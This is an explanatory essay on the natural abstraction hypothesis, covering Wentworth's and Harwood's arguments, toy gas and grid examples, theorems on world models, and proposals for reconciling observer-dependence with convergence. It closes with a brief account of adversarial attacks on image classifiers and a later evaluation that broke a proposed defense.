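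Lewis would accept the hypothesis's central idea, that the world and not the observer makes some concepts better than others. But he may rank concepts differently from Wentworth, because he judges them by how simply they can be defined, while the mathematics of natural latents is concerned with prediction. In the four-state chain, "1 or 2" and "1 or 3" are equally simple to define from the individual states, but only one predicts the future. Temperature has a long definition if one has to list its basis in gases, solids and radiation, but it is an excellent summary of all of them.

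In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example was a picture of black and white stripes, made of 900 dots, with varying amounts of random noise added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, one can describe the stripes in a few words and then specify the errors in about 420 bits. If each dot has a 50% chance of being wrong, mentioning the stripes doesn't shorten the description. Dennett applied this idea to the Game of Life, where a "glider" of five live cells moves one square diagonally every four steps. Somebody who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without calculating any cells, although the prediction fails if the glider hits something.

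He thought that beliefs and desires were real in the same way, because attributing them to people lets us predict what they will do with little effort. Later philosophers have tried to make this standard more exact. Manolo Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona derive a test from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce some data when given certain other information.

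Dennett would accept that abstractions can exist before anyone notices them, but not that there is always a single best set. He imagined two observers who see different patterns in the same noisy data. One uses a simple description and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a more complicated description and makes fewer. They disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about who is right. James McAllister similarly notes that data contain a great many patterns, and asks how anyone could tell which are evidence of something in the world.

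Crutchfield and Shalizi's uniqueness result answers part of this. If both observers want the smallest summary that keeps all the predictive information, they will arrive at the same one. The Bactra Review leaves open what this means for Quine or Dennett. Dennett's observers, however, both accept some errors to get a shorter description, and the result doesn't determine how many they should accept. An observer thinking about a forest faces the same choice, because a summary that kept all the predictive information would be far too large to use.

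## How concepts depend on senses, goals and computing limits

An observer that can't store every detail of a forest has to leave most of them out, and which ones it keeps may depend on what it can sense, what it wants and how much it can compute. If such differences usually lead to different concepts, very different minds won't converge on the same ones, and the hypothesis's most interesting claim is false. Alfred Harwood, who works on the theory of goal-directed systems, argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that they do, and that two systems share a concept almost entirely because the systems are alike rather than because of any fact about the world.

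### Senses

Martín Soto had made a similar argument to Wentworth in a conversation earlier that year. A pressure gauge sorts the microstates of a gas into groups, one for each reading, and every other instrument sorts them in its own way. An observer can ignore some of these distinctions to save effort, but can't add any that its instruments don't make. Pressure, volume and temperature are natural for people because they keep nearly all the information that human instruments give about the later state of the gas. An observer with different instruments starts from different distinctions, so its best summary may be different too. Wentworth agreed. He had already told Soto that observers don't get to pick which macrostates to track, because the limited precision of their measurements mostly determines this in advance.

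Harwood imagines two systems with the same goals that explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through an otherwise identical black-and-white camera. The first may form a concept of blue, and the second won't. Harwood doesn't expect defenders of the hypothesis to accept this as a refutation, since the difference obviously comes from the cameras. But he suspects that a similar counterexample exists for any concept, because one can always build a system whose senses are too poor to form it.

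Wentworth replied that systems don't need similar senses for their concepts to converge, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 when he spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and found that a thermometer just beyond the red end, where he could see nothing, still warmed up. Redundancy makes discoveries like this more likely, because when a quantity leaves traces in many places, an observer who can't detect one of them can use another.

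This reply works better for the concept of wavelength than for that of blue. A system with a black-and-white camera could build a spectrometer and learn that light comes in different wavelengths, but it would have no reason to single out the range people call blue, about 450 to 490 nanometres. People also see some physically different mixtures of light as the same colour, because those mixtures affect the eye's three kinds of colour receptor in the same way. The system would have to study people to learn which mixtures look the same to them.

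Harwood also suggested that a deaf-blind person who relied on smell would form different concepts from a sighted person who couldn't smell. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* objected that deaf-blind people can handle the same concepts as everyone else. The commenter cited Tadoma, a method of understanding speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned to speak through touch. These cases show that people can learn concepts through touch instead of sight or hearing. They are weaker evidence about which concepts a person would form alone, because Keller learned from people who already had the concepts and worked hard to teach her.

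### Goals and a gas of four particles

Better instruments can make up for poor senses, but an observer's concepts still depend on its goals. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) builds this dependence into its definition of an abstraction as a small set of summaries for answering a particular set of queries about a system. The abstraction's quality depends on how close its answers come to the true ones, averaged over those queries. A frictionless plane is a good abstraction for predicting how fast a block slides down a polished slope, but a useless one for predicting how much the slope warms up.

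Millidge also offers a reason why one summary often answers many queries. When many independent parts add up, their total nearly always follows a bell curve, whatever the parts are like. For example, the total of a thousand dice has a mean of 3,500 and a standard deviation of about 54. Those two numbers are enough to answer almost any question about the total, but not to work out how the first die landed.

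Soto raised the same problem for gases. Suppose an observer cares only about where one particle will be. Grouping the gas's microstates by pressure seems unrelated to grouping them by that particle's position, so Soto concluded that this observer would have no use for pressure. Wentworth thought pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary, because chaos soon makes any other measurement useless.

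We can test this on a toy gas. Four numbered particles sit in a box, each equally likely to start in the left or the right half. We then reshuffle them at random, preserving only the number on the left.

| Particles on the left at the start | Probability | Chance that particle 1 is on the left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 100% |

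The complete starting arrangement gives 0.22 bits of information about which side particle 1 will be on later, and the number of particles on the left contains all of that information. Particle 1's own starting side gives only 0.05 bits. It is informative only because a high count is slightly more likely when particle 1 starts on the left, so it adds nothing for an observer who already knows the count. An observer who cares about one particle should therefore track the same quantity as one who cares about the whole gas, as Wentworth said.

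Soto was right that the quantity is much less useful to an observer who cares about one particle. The starting count gives 2.03 bits about the later count, which it determines exactly, but only 0.22 bits about particle 1. With a hundred particles, it would give about 0.007 bits about any one of them, and with 10²³, practically nothing. Someone who cared about a single molecule of real gas could ignore the count and guess. Wentworth allowed for such cases. He said that if an observer wants to know the tenth binary digit of a particle's position, no earlier measurement helps and the best summary is empty.

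In this gas, a goal can make the natural summary almost worthless, but it can't make a different summary better. The second point holds only if the particles mix thoroughly enough before the moment the observer cares about. If there were only a 10% chance of a reshuffle before then, particle 1's starting side would give 0.77 bits about its later side, while the count would still give 0.22. An observer whose goals concern the next instant therefore has good reason to track individual particles, if its instruments allow it.

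### Top halves and outer rims

Harwood's best example involves two systems that differ only in their goals. Their world is a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white at random. Each system sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, it receives a score. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both must use short programs, which can't contain a separate rule for every pixel. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "rim" and "middle".

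The two sets of concepts are unrelated. Ten of the 18 pixels in each half are on the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A grid that earns A the full 36 points earns B only 18, the average for a random grid.

But unlike a gas, the grid has no process that wipes out most of the detail and leaves a few quantities behind. Its pixels start out independent of one another, so none carries information about the rest, and each keeps its colour until the player flips it. The mathematics of natural latents therefore yields no categories for the grid, so the only categories come from the scoring rule.

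A system that might have to play by either scoring rule needs four regions, because it has to distinguish the top and bottom parts of both the rim and the middle. Six well-chosen scoring rules would be enough to separate all 36 pixels, leaving the system with no summary at all. In the fully reshuffled gas, by contrast, an observer could add any number of goals about the later arrangement and would still need only the count from the starting one.

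Harwood's game therefore shows that goals determine concepts where the world preserves everything. How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on how much of the world is like the grid. A library is rather like the grid, because books stay where people put them. A reader may reasonably sort the same books by subject, a removal firm by weight and an insurer by price.

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that the result changes if both systems play on the same grid. B's goal is then part of A's environment, so A needs the concept of a rim to predict what B will do. Harwood gives a similar example about honeybees. Bees have a use for the concept of a dance that means "nectar about 40 metres away", and most people don't. Harwood notes that biologists took years to learn to read the dance, and did so because they wanted to understand bees. He objects to calling this convergence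 "natural" if it happens only when one system sets out to study the other.

### When goals arrive late

Wentworth's main reply about goals was that some of them require a broad stock of concepts. If the players of a board game don't find out how to win until late in the game, it makes sense for them to start by collecting resources, gathering information and building tools that would help with almost any way of winning. An observer in this position needs concepts that are useful for many purposes. Wentworth thinks humans are in this position, and that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous will be too.

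Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the formal version of this argument by repairing a famous result from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room's temperature. They proved only that the best regulator without unnecessary randomness always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. A device that always takes the same action would meet this condition. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that the theorem's definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one.

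In Wentworth's version, often called the Gooder Regulator theorem, an observer receives data in two rounds. After the first round, which is about the system, it stores a note and forgets the rest. The second round determines what game it is playing, meaning which actions pay off in which states of the system. The observer then acts. Wentworth assumes that it acts optimally and keeps its note as short as possible. He also assumes that whenever two pieces of first-round data justify different beliefs about the system, at least one possible game calls for different actions.

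The proof compares two pieces of early data. If they justify the same beliefs, the same actions are best in every game, so the shortest note won't distinguish between them. If they justify different beliefs, the best actions differ in at least one game, and an observer who doesn't yet know whether that game is coming has to record the difference. The shortest note must therefore correspond one-to-one with what the observer should believe about the system, although it can be written in any code.

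The toy gas illustrates the theorem. An observer looks at the four particles, writes a note, and waits for the reshuffle. Someone then offers a choice between a prize if particle 1 is on the left and a lottery ticket for the same prize with a known chance of winning. If the ticket always has a 50% chance, the note only has to record whether most of the particles started on the left. But the note needs more detail if the ticket's chance might be 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. If one particle started on the left, the observer should bet on particle 1 only against the 1/8 ticket. If two did, it should also bet on particle 1 against the 3/8 ticket, and so on. The best choices differ for each of the five possible counts, so the note has to record the count. The observer therefore needs the natural summary of the whole gas, even though it cares only about particle 1 and the prize.

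Two observers playing entirely different games would also have to keep the same information, if both sets of games concern the same system and are rich enough. This is the best argument that convergence doesn't require similar goals. But varied games are not always rich enough. Suppose an observer bets, at many different odds, on whether particles 2 and 3 will end up on the same side. The chance is 100% if the count is 0 or 4, 50% if it is 1 or 3, and 33% if it is 2. This observer needs to know how uneven the split is, but not which side has more particles.

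The theorem also assumes that the system the games are about has already been chosen. If every possible game depended only on the rim of Harwood's grid, the observer would keep only information about the rim. Like the earlier result about bottlenecks, the theorem doesn't show that the note contains separate parts that correspond to concepts.

### One goal or many

More recent theorems measure how much an agent must learn to achieve its goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent with a single goal in an environment with n states, where it can take m actions in each state. A policy specifies one action for every state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If all environments are equally likely initially, each policy is best in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is best therefore provides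 exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds whichever states the agent is rewarded for reaching, as long as the rewards aren't all the same.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. That is very little compared with a full description of the environment, which needs 1,900 independent probabilities for the outcomes of actions. Two agents with different goals would each carry 46 bits, but not necessarily the same ones.

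An agent that can achieve many goals has to know far more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of opening a door. A researcher asks the agent to try it 100 times and to commit beforehand to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It will switch when k is about 30, which reveals the probability that its behaviour depends on.

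The theorem limits the error in such an estimate. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps, the error for this door is at most about 7 percentage points. For goals with up to 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.7 points. But if the agent is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices give no information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they mastered longer goals.

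Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, supports the same view. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a model adequate if a planner using it gets the right values for a chosen set of policies. When there are few policies and few ways of valuing outcomes, many different models are adequate, and according to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), they can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the task. Adding policies or ways of valuing outcomes rules out more models until only the true one remains. Engineers mostly want the freedom to leave things out, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) advises that a model need capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

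These results support convergence on information, which is a weaker claim than convergence on concepts. Richens and colleagues recover a table of probabilities for moving between states, and they assume that the agent sees those states completely and that everyone has already agreed what the states are. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents. But a complete model of a forest would give the probability of every change to every leaf, and two agents with that model might not both summarise it using the concept "tree". Whether they would depends on whether the forest is more like the gas or the grid.

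Soto asked about goals because Wentworth hopes researchers can direct an AI using the concepts inside it. Soto worried that an AI might develop a strange goal during training, such as one about "molecular squiggles", and that its concepts might then shift to suit that goal until people could no longer understand them. Wentworth answered that people can pick up basically any natural abstraction when they need it, so they could probably understand the squiggles once they paid attention.

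A commenter on the conversation thought that this answer did not distinguish between forming a concept from observations of the world and working out what somebody else's concept means. Understanding an unfamiliar concept may require learning many others first, each building on earlier ones, and a person with limited time might never finish, even if all of those concepts are natural. Biologists spent years on the honeybee's dance, which suggests that this difficulty is real, and a bee's concepts are presumably simpler than those of an advanced AI. The commenter also argued that general-purpose concepts cover only the means to a goal. A system with an unusual final goal would need extra concepts to describe the goal itself, much as somebody who keeps a religious diet needs the concept of kosher food.

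### Computing limits

A system with enough memory doesn't need to summarise anything. Harwood imagines a program for the grid game that contains a separate instruction for each pixel and colour, such as "if the cursor is on the top-left pixel and the pixel is white, flip it". This lookup table has 72 entries and plays perfectly. A program that instead uses an abstraction, grouping the pixels into a top half and a bottom half, behaves identically but needs only four instructions, plus a definition of each half. A training process that penalises long programs heavily will tend to find the shorter program. Otherwise, it may well find the table.

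A system can also have too little computing capacity to form a concept. In another of Harwood's examples, a tarantula is elected president of Bulgaria and attends lectures on the country's history. It still has no concept of Bulgaria, because a spider's brain can't hold one. Harwood concludes that two systems need similar physical limits to form similar concepts.

Wentworth accepts that a system can reason without natural abstractions. In his reply to Harwood, he described three ways to reason about the world. A system can work at the lowest level of detail, which gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation. It can use a summary that doesn't fit the world, which takes little computation but leads to mistakes. Or it can reason efficiently and correctly, which he claims requires natural abstractions. A system that avoids them might need to simulate everything at the quantum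 level, or need exponentially more training data. He therefore expects practically all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the problem. On a 6-by-6 grid, the lookup table is only 18 times as long as the short program's four instructions, a negligible difference for a modern computer. On a grid of a thousand by a thousand, the table needs two million entries, while the short program stays the same length. The number of possible states of a gas grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so no computer could list them, and the same is true of a forest. For systems of moderate size, however, how much computation is practical depends on the hardware. A shopkeeper may think about "regular customers" as a group, while a computer can predict each person's purchases from a separate record without grouping them.

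Limited memory also makes goals matter more. Suppose an observer of the toy gas can store only one yes-or-no answer, which is too little to record the count. There are 15 ways to split the five possible counts into two groups, and the reshuffle preserves them all. Recording whether more than half of the particles are on the left gives 0.12 bits about particle 1's later side. Recording whether the count is odd or even gives none, although it's ideal for somebody who has bet on an odd count. An observer with room for the whole count wouldn't have to choose. Goals therefore influence concepts most when a natural summary exists but is slightly too big for the observer to keep.

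### Which similarities convergence requires

Harwood listed what two systems would have to share before their concepts converged. He worried that adding enough conditions would turn the hypothesis into what he called the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the idea that systems will share concepts if they are identical in every respect. Wentworth replied to each condition.

| What two systems might have to share | Harwood's view | Wentworth's reply |
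|---|---|---|
| Environment | Required | Required, for the most part |
| Senses | Required, at least roughly | Not required, but bigger differences call for more capable systems |
| Selection pressures and physical limits | Required | Not required, if they favour general-purpose abilities and the system acquires them |
| Goals | Required | Not required, on the same condition |

The condition about environments is uncontroversial. Somebody who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one, and nobody thinks this counts against the hypothesis. But Wentworth said that a failure to converge on the same concepts across different pressures, limits and goals is one of the standard findings that would falsify it.

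However, the findings count only if the systems have general-purpose abilities, which may make the claim circular. Wentworth wrote that a fully general system must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment. If that is what "general" means, a system that lacks one of them isn't general, so it can't be a counterexample. Soto made a related complaint in the comments on his conversation, after a reader suggested that natural concepts pick out the parts of the world with the most influence over other parts. He answered that any quantity influences a vast number of others if we can define the others however we like, so the suggestion works only for somebody who has already decided which effects matter.

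The claim isn't circular if researchers measure ability by results. Richens and colleagues define a capable agent by how often it achieves its goals, without mentioning its concepts, and then prove that it must have certain information. Their conclusion is substantive because it could have been false. Wentworth's statement about generality can likewise be read as a prediction that no system will do well at a wide range of tasks without the natural abstractions.

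Circularity can return through the choice of tasks. For example, only systems with English categories would pass a test based on English captions. Nayebi (2026) proves a relevant convergence theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. It covers agents that see only part of their environment and bet on what will happen after various actions. If two such agents make almost no avoidable mistakes on average, and remember only the distinctions the bets require, their memories are the same apart from labelling. The theorem assumes that both agents face the same bets, so it would apply to two players of Harwood's game with the same scoring rule, but not to A and B.

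A fair test would therefore give two systems separate and varied sets of goals, none of which mentions the concept being tested. Researchers would judge each system's ability by how well it achieved its goals, and only then check whether both had the concept. The Gooder Regulator theorem predicts that the systems will have the same information if both sets of goals are rich enough, and researchers can check that richness without knowing what the systems have learned. In a simulated world like the toy gas, where the natural summary is known beforehand, the experiment could produce a clear failure. The results would be harder to interpret in the real world, where nobody has a list of natural abstractions to check against.

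Wentworth's claim has also become weaker in one respect. In 2021 he predicted that a wide variety of systems would learn and use approximately the same summaries. In his replies to Soto and Harwood, he says that a capable system may use only some of them at any given time, but could learn the others if it needed to. An AI could satisfy this version while reasoning mostly in terms that no person has ever used.

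He did make one prediction that also covers less capable systems. He expects each environment to have a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker systems to use some of them, with more overlap between systems that have similar senses and goals. They shouldn't use concepts that vary continuously from one to the next. This prediction doesn't require a definition of general ability, but the toy gas shows how hard it could be to test. Suppose one observer records only whether the count is odd, and another records only whether it's above two. Both use part of the natural summary, but neither can work out what the other recorded. Someone who compared their records without knowing about the count would probably conclude that the two observers had nothing in common.

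## Ways to reconcile this dependence with universality

People nearly always agree about what counts as a cat or a pain, but they argue about whether turquoise is blue or green, and whether a given law makes anyone freer. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research statement from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, uses similar examples to ask how far we can choose our concepts. It also asks when two people's concepts differ because one of them is mistaken, and when they differ only because the people have different goals. Both questions need answers if concepts depend on senses, goals and computing limits but some of them are still universal.

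Wentworth and his critics have made five main proposals, which keep different parts of the 2021 hypothesis and its three claims: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

| Proposal | Central claim | What it keeps of the 2021 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete set | The world offers separate natural abstractions, and observers differ only in which ones they use | All three claims, except that minds share a menu and may choose differently from it |
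| Averaging | A concept is natural if it serves most observers and goals well | Convergence, as a matter of degree |
| Graded dependence | Small changes in an observer's goals change its concepts only a little | Convergence among observers with fairly similar goals |
| Objective abstractions | The world has a correct set of abstractions, but minds may not adopt it | Abstractability |
| Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis | Similar pressures and surroundings produce similar concepts | Convergence among similar learners |

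### A menu of separate concepts

People who have always lived on a tropical island have no concept of snow. Wentworth doesn't count this against the hypothesis, because he thinks they would recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they moved somewhere cold. In his view, the world determines which natural abstractions are available, and which of them a mind learns depends on its needs, senses and experience.

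He also claims the set is discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another. Two people may define snow in slightly different words, but he doesn't expect their intuitive concepts of snow to differ only slightly. A skier may distinguish powder from slush, and each of those is a separate concept.

Discreteness would help to explain how people understand one another's words. If there were a million possible concepts, a listener would need only about twenty clues, each ruling out half the remaining candidates, to identify the one a speaker meant. If concepts shaded continuously into one another, no finite number of such clues would be enough. Discreteness would also explain how people can learn more about a thing while keeping the same concept of it. When botanists saw through microscopes that wood consists of cells, they learned a new fact about trees rather than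 adopting a new concept of "cell-trees".

Some concepts clearly aren't natural abstractions. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that the metre can't be one, because other cultures measured in yards, cubits and stadia. But they were all measuring distance, and if history ran again, people would presumably still think that trees are taller than grass.

Colour is harder to reconcile with universality. Wentworth predicted that agents would not use a continuum of concepts, but people seem to do so with colours. The border between blue and green could fall anywhere in a continuous range of wavelengths, and different languages put it in different places. One can reply that wavelength is natural and "blue" is a human convenience, like the metre. But if Wentworth's defenders reclassify every such case as unnatural, nothing can refute the prediction. A better test would be to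 simulate a world, calculate its natural abstractions, and then check whether the concepts of systems trained there cluster around those abstractions, with gaps between the clusters.

The existing mathematics only partly supports discreteness. For a given pair of parts, an exact natural latent is unique up to relabelling. But the choice of parts can vary, since Alice and Bob could make their first split of Eisenstat's random walk at any step near the middle.

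John Maxwell distinguished two easily confused versions of the hypothesis. The unique abstraction hypothesis holds that there is one definitive set of abstractions on which people and AIs will converge. The useful abstraction hypothesis holds only that a finite set of abstractions is useful for prediction, and that this set is small enough for an AI that searches widely to find the ones people use. European navigators, for example, plotted a moving ship on a fixed chart, while navigators in the Caroline Islands pictured the canoe as still and the islands as moving past it. The existence of both methods counts against a unique set of abstractions, but not against a small set of useful ones.

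A commenter suggested that both versions could be true. The complete summary of a system might be unique, while each real observer learns only the part relevant to its senses and goals. The two navigators fit this account, since both track the vessel's position relative to the islands, and either could translate the other's description. But a finite set of abstractions can still be very large. In the toy gas of four particles, there are 15 yes-or-no questions about how many particles are on the left. With a hundred particles there are about 10³⁰, and an AI that needs the answer to one of them has no particular reason to choose the same one as a person. Maxwell's weaker version therefore depends on how many useful abstractions there are, and nobody has estimated that number for a real system.

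### Averaging over observers

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth, Soto (2024) suggested removing the dependence on observers by averaging over them. A property would count as natural if it were a good summary for most observers and goals, or for most in some chosen class. An unfamiliar observer from the same class would then probably find it useful. Soto acknowledged that the average would be of little use if members of the class needed very different summaries, and he concluded that the important question is how much observers converge.

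He also expected that weighting the observers would be tricky, and the toy gas shows why. Suppose each observer can record only one yes-or-no answer about the starting count. Some observers bet on which side particle 1 ends up on, and the rest on whether the count is odd. Recording whether more than half the particles are on the left happens to give both groups 0.12 bits about their bets. Recording whether the count is odd gives 1 bit to those who bet on it and nothing to the others.

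| Share of observers who bet on an odd count | Average bits from "more than half?" | Average bits from "odd?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.50 |

"Odd" becomes the more natural concept once about one observer in eight bets on it, although the gas hasn't changed. The result also depends on averaging bits. If a concept's score were the number of observers it helped at all, "more than half" would win or tie for every mixture of observers. If observers had room to record the whole count, they would all record the same thing and the weights wouldn't matter. In this example, averaging gives an answer that doesn't depend on the weights or the scoring rule only where the observers would have agreed without it.

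For real observers, no weighting is obviously right. Counting each existing creature equally would give ants far more influence than people. Counting every possible goal equally would give enormous weight to arbitrary ones, such as wanting a particular pattern of black and white pixels. Favouring simple goals would require a language for measuring simplicity, and that language would have its own concepts built in.

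### Small changes of goal

According to Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alex Altair, another agent foundations researcher, suggested that a system's concepts might depend only gradually on its goals. A small change in a system's goal would change its concepts only slightly, and a large change in its concepts would require an exponentially different goal. One could always invent a goal that produced strange concepts, but it would be complicated and contrived. Testing this requires ways to measure how much two goals differ and how much two sets of concepts differ. Harwood hadn't found any work that supplied them.

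His own grid game shows that the idea can fail under a simple measure. Suppose a player's score gives 51% of the weight to System A's rule, which rewards black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and 49% to System B's, which rewards a white rim and a black middle. The rules favour the same colour for 18 of the 36 pixels and opposite colours for the other 18. Where they conflict, the player should follow the rule with more weight, so it plays exactly as A would and needs only the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Moving two percentage points of weight from A's rule to B's replaces both concepts, because the player should then play exactly as B would and needs only "rim" and "middle".

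In the gas, an observer with enough memory would still record the same count after a similar shift between two bets. So gradual dependence may hold in worlds that wipe out most detail but not in worlds that preserve it. Defining the difference between goals by how differently the best players behave would put the two mixtures of scoring rules far apart, but it would also come close to assuming the conclusion.

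Altair's idea also seems to conflict with discreteness, because a mind can only switch between separate concepts, not drift from one to another. The two are compatible if a mind has thousands of concepts and a small change of goal adds or removes a few. Another reader of Harwood's post thought of concepts as differing in how easy they are to use. In this view, the strong form of the hypothesis is that there is a clear gap between the easy ones and the rest. A small change of goal would then usually leave a mind using the same concept, and a larger one might make it switch.

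### Abstractions that nobody has to use

Harwood's most cautious option is to keep the claim that the universe has an objective set of abstractions but drop the claim that most minds will converge on it. These abstractions could be like general relativity, which may be the correct way to think about gravity even though an agent might never learn it. The agent might not care about gravity, be born before anyone had developed the mathematics, or have goals for which Newton's theory is good enough.

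Harwood puts much of the technical work on natural abstractions in this category, including the results based on the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them.

This option makes no predictions about minds, so no discovery about an AI's concepts could refute it. It could be refuted by finding that most realistic systems have no short summary, or have many incompatible ones that are equally good. It also protects the hypothesis from Harwood's claim that he could design a system to lack any given abstraction. A commenter offered the counting numbers, "full" and "empty", and "bigger" and "smaller" as counterexamples. If abstractions can be objective without being shared, the hypothesis doesn't depend on who is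 right, because three can be real even if some minds have no concept of it.

This safety has a serious drawback. The mind-first approach in John Wentworth's 2025 plan uses neural networks to learn about abstractions in the world, so it depends on the networks having adopted them.

According to Harwood, one way to recover convergence would be to prove that the objective abstractions are also the most useful ones, perhaps by showing that an agent whose goals can't be expressed in terms of them can do no better than acting at random. That is roughly true for an observer who wants the tenth binary digit of a gas particle's position. But it isn't true on the grid, where System A gets a perfect score without any natural latents to use, so any such theorem would have to be limited to worlds that destroy most detail.

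### Sharks, dolphins and concepts

Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct reptiles, evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors. All of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of water favours a streamlined shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that concepts converge in the same way when different learners face similar pressures in similar environments.

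Biologists also study contingency, the dependence of one feature on another that might not have existed. The shark's shape depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look nothing like sharks. The post predicts that concepts are contingent too, and that they may depend on how a learner is built, what it senses, or which simpler concepts it acquired earlier.

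It attributes convergence mainly to the pressure to compress. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from describing its surroundings briefly. Treating an apple as a single object, for example, replaces about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom with a few numbers. Arithmetic also saves effort, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it again for sheep and coins.

Two learners should then have more concepts in common the more of their environment they share. Aliens who live under the same physics as us should discover arithmetic, geometry and causes. If they are also roughly our size and live at roughly our speed, they should have concepts like ours for solid objects, liquids, containers and paths. Aliens who studied the Earth, or learned from human data, should also acquire "apple", "money" and "promise". Differences in senses would reduce the overlap. *The Platonic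 Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that AI models are converging on a shared picture of reality, makes a similar exception, noting that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

The post presents its hypothesis as weaker than Wentworth's and more likely to be true. If a wide variety of minds converged, similar learners would too, but convergence among similar learners doesn't show that the shared concept comes from the world. Two copies of Harwood's System A would both learn "top half" because the scoring rule favours it, though nothing in the grid itself does. On the post's view, natural latents are one important cause of convergence among several.

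A weaker claim is also harder to refute. Whenever two learners form different concepts, someone can say that their pressures weren't similar enough, which leads to what Harwood called the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis. The clearest evidence against the weaker claim would be two learners that had the same design, data and training but different random starting points, and ended up with unrelated concepts. If learners with very different designs and goals had concepts that agreed even in extreme cases, that would count against the claim's emphasis on contingency, because there would be less reason to think the agreement fragile.

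### Image classifiers under optimisation

The post's main example is image classification. A trained neural network and a person usually give the same answer for an ordinary photograph of an apple. But someone with access to the network can calculate a faint pattern that, when added to the photograph, makes the network confidently label the apple a toaster, while a person barely notices any change. The gap also appears without an attacker. If a program optimises an image by adjusting it to raise the network's "apple" score as high as possible, the result stops resembling what people mean by an apple. The network's concept of an apple therefore matches the human one on ordinary pictures but diverges from it under optimisation.

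Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attributed part of the gap to how engineers train these networks. People see objects from changing distances and angles, and their eyes constantly make small movements, whereas a network gets one sharp, still picture with one label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore showed their network several versions of each picture at once. For a picture 32 pixels wide, the versions were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with random noise and small changes in position, contrast and colour. They also noticed that when a pattern added to a picture of a dog makes a network's final output "car", the intermediate layers often still respond to a dog. So they took predictions from several layers and combined them with CrossMax, a rule that prevents any one layer from dominating.

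When they searched for changes to an image that would alter this network's answer, many of the changes they found made sense to people. One change turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white parts of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if the learners are designed to be consistent across scales.

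The post also credits the method with a massive gain in robustness, which later tests did not support. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their networks with a standard set of programs that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and reported about 72% accuracy on a dataset with ten kinds of object and 48% on one with a hundred. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the published code and got 62% and 48% from the same attacks. They found that CrossMax and the random noise made it hard for the attacking programs to find effective changes. So they searched for damaging images on a version of the network that averaged its layers, repeating each step with many random draws of the noise, and then tested the original network on those images. Its accuracy fell to 11% and 14%.

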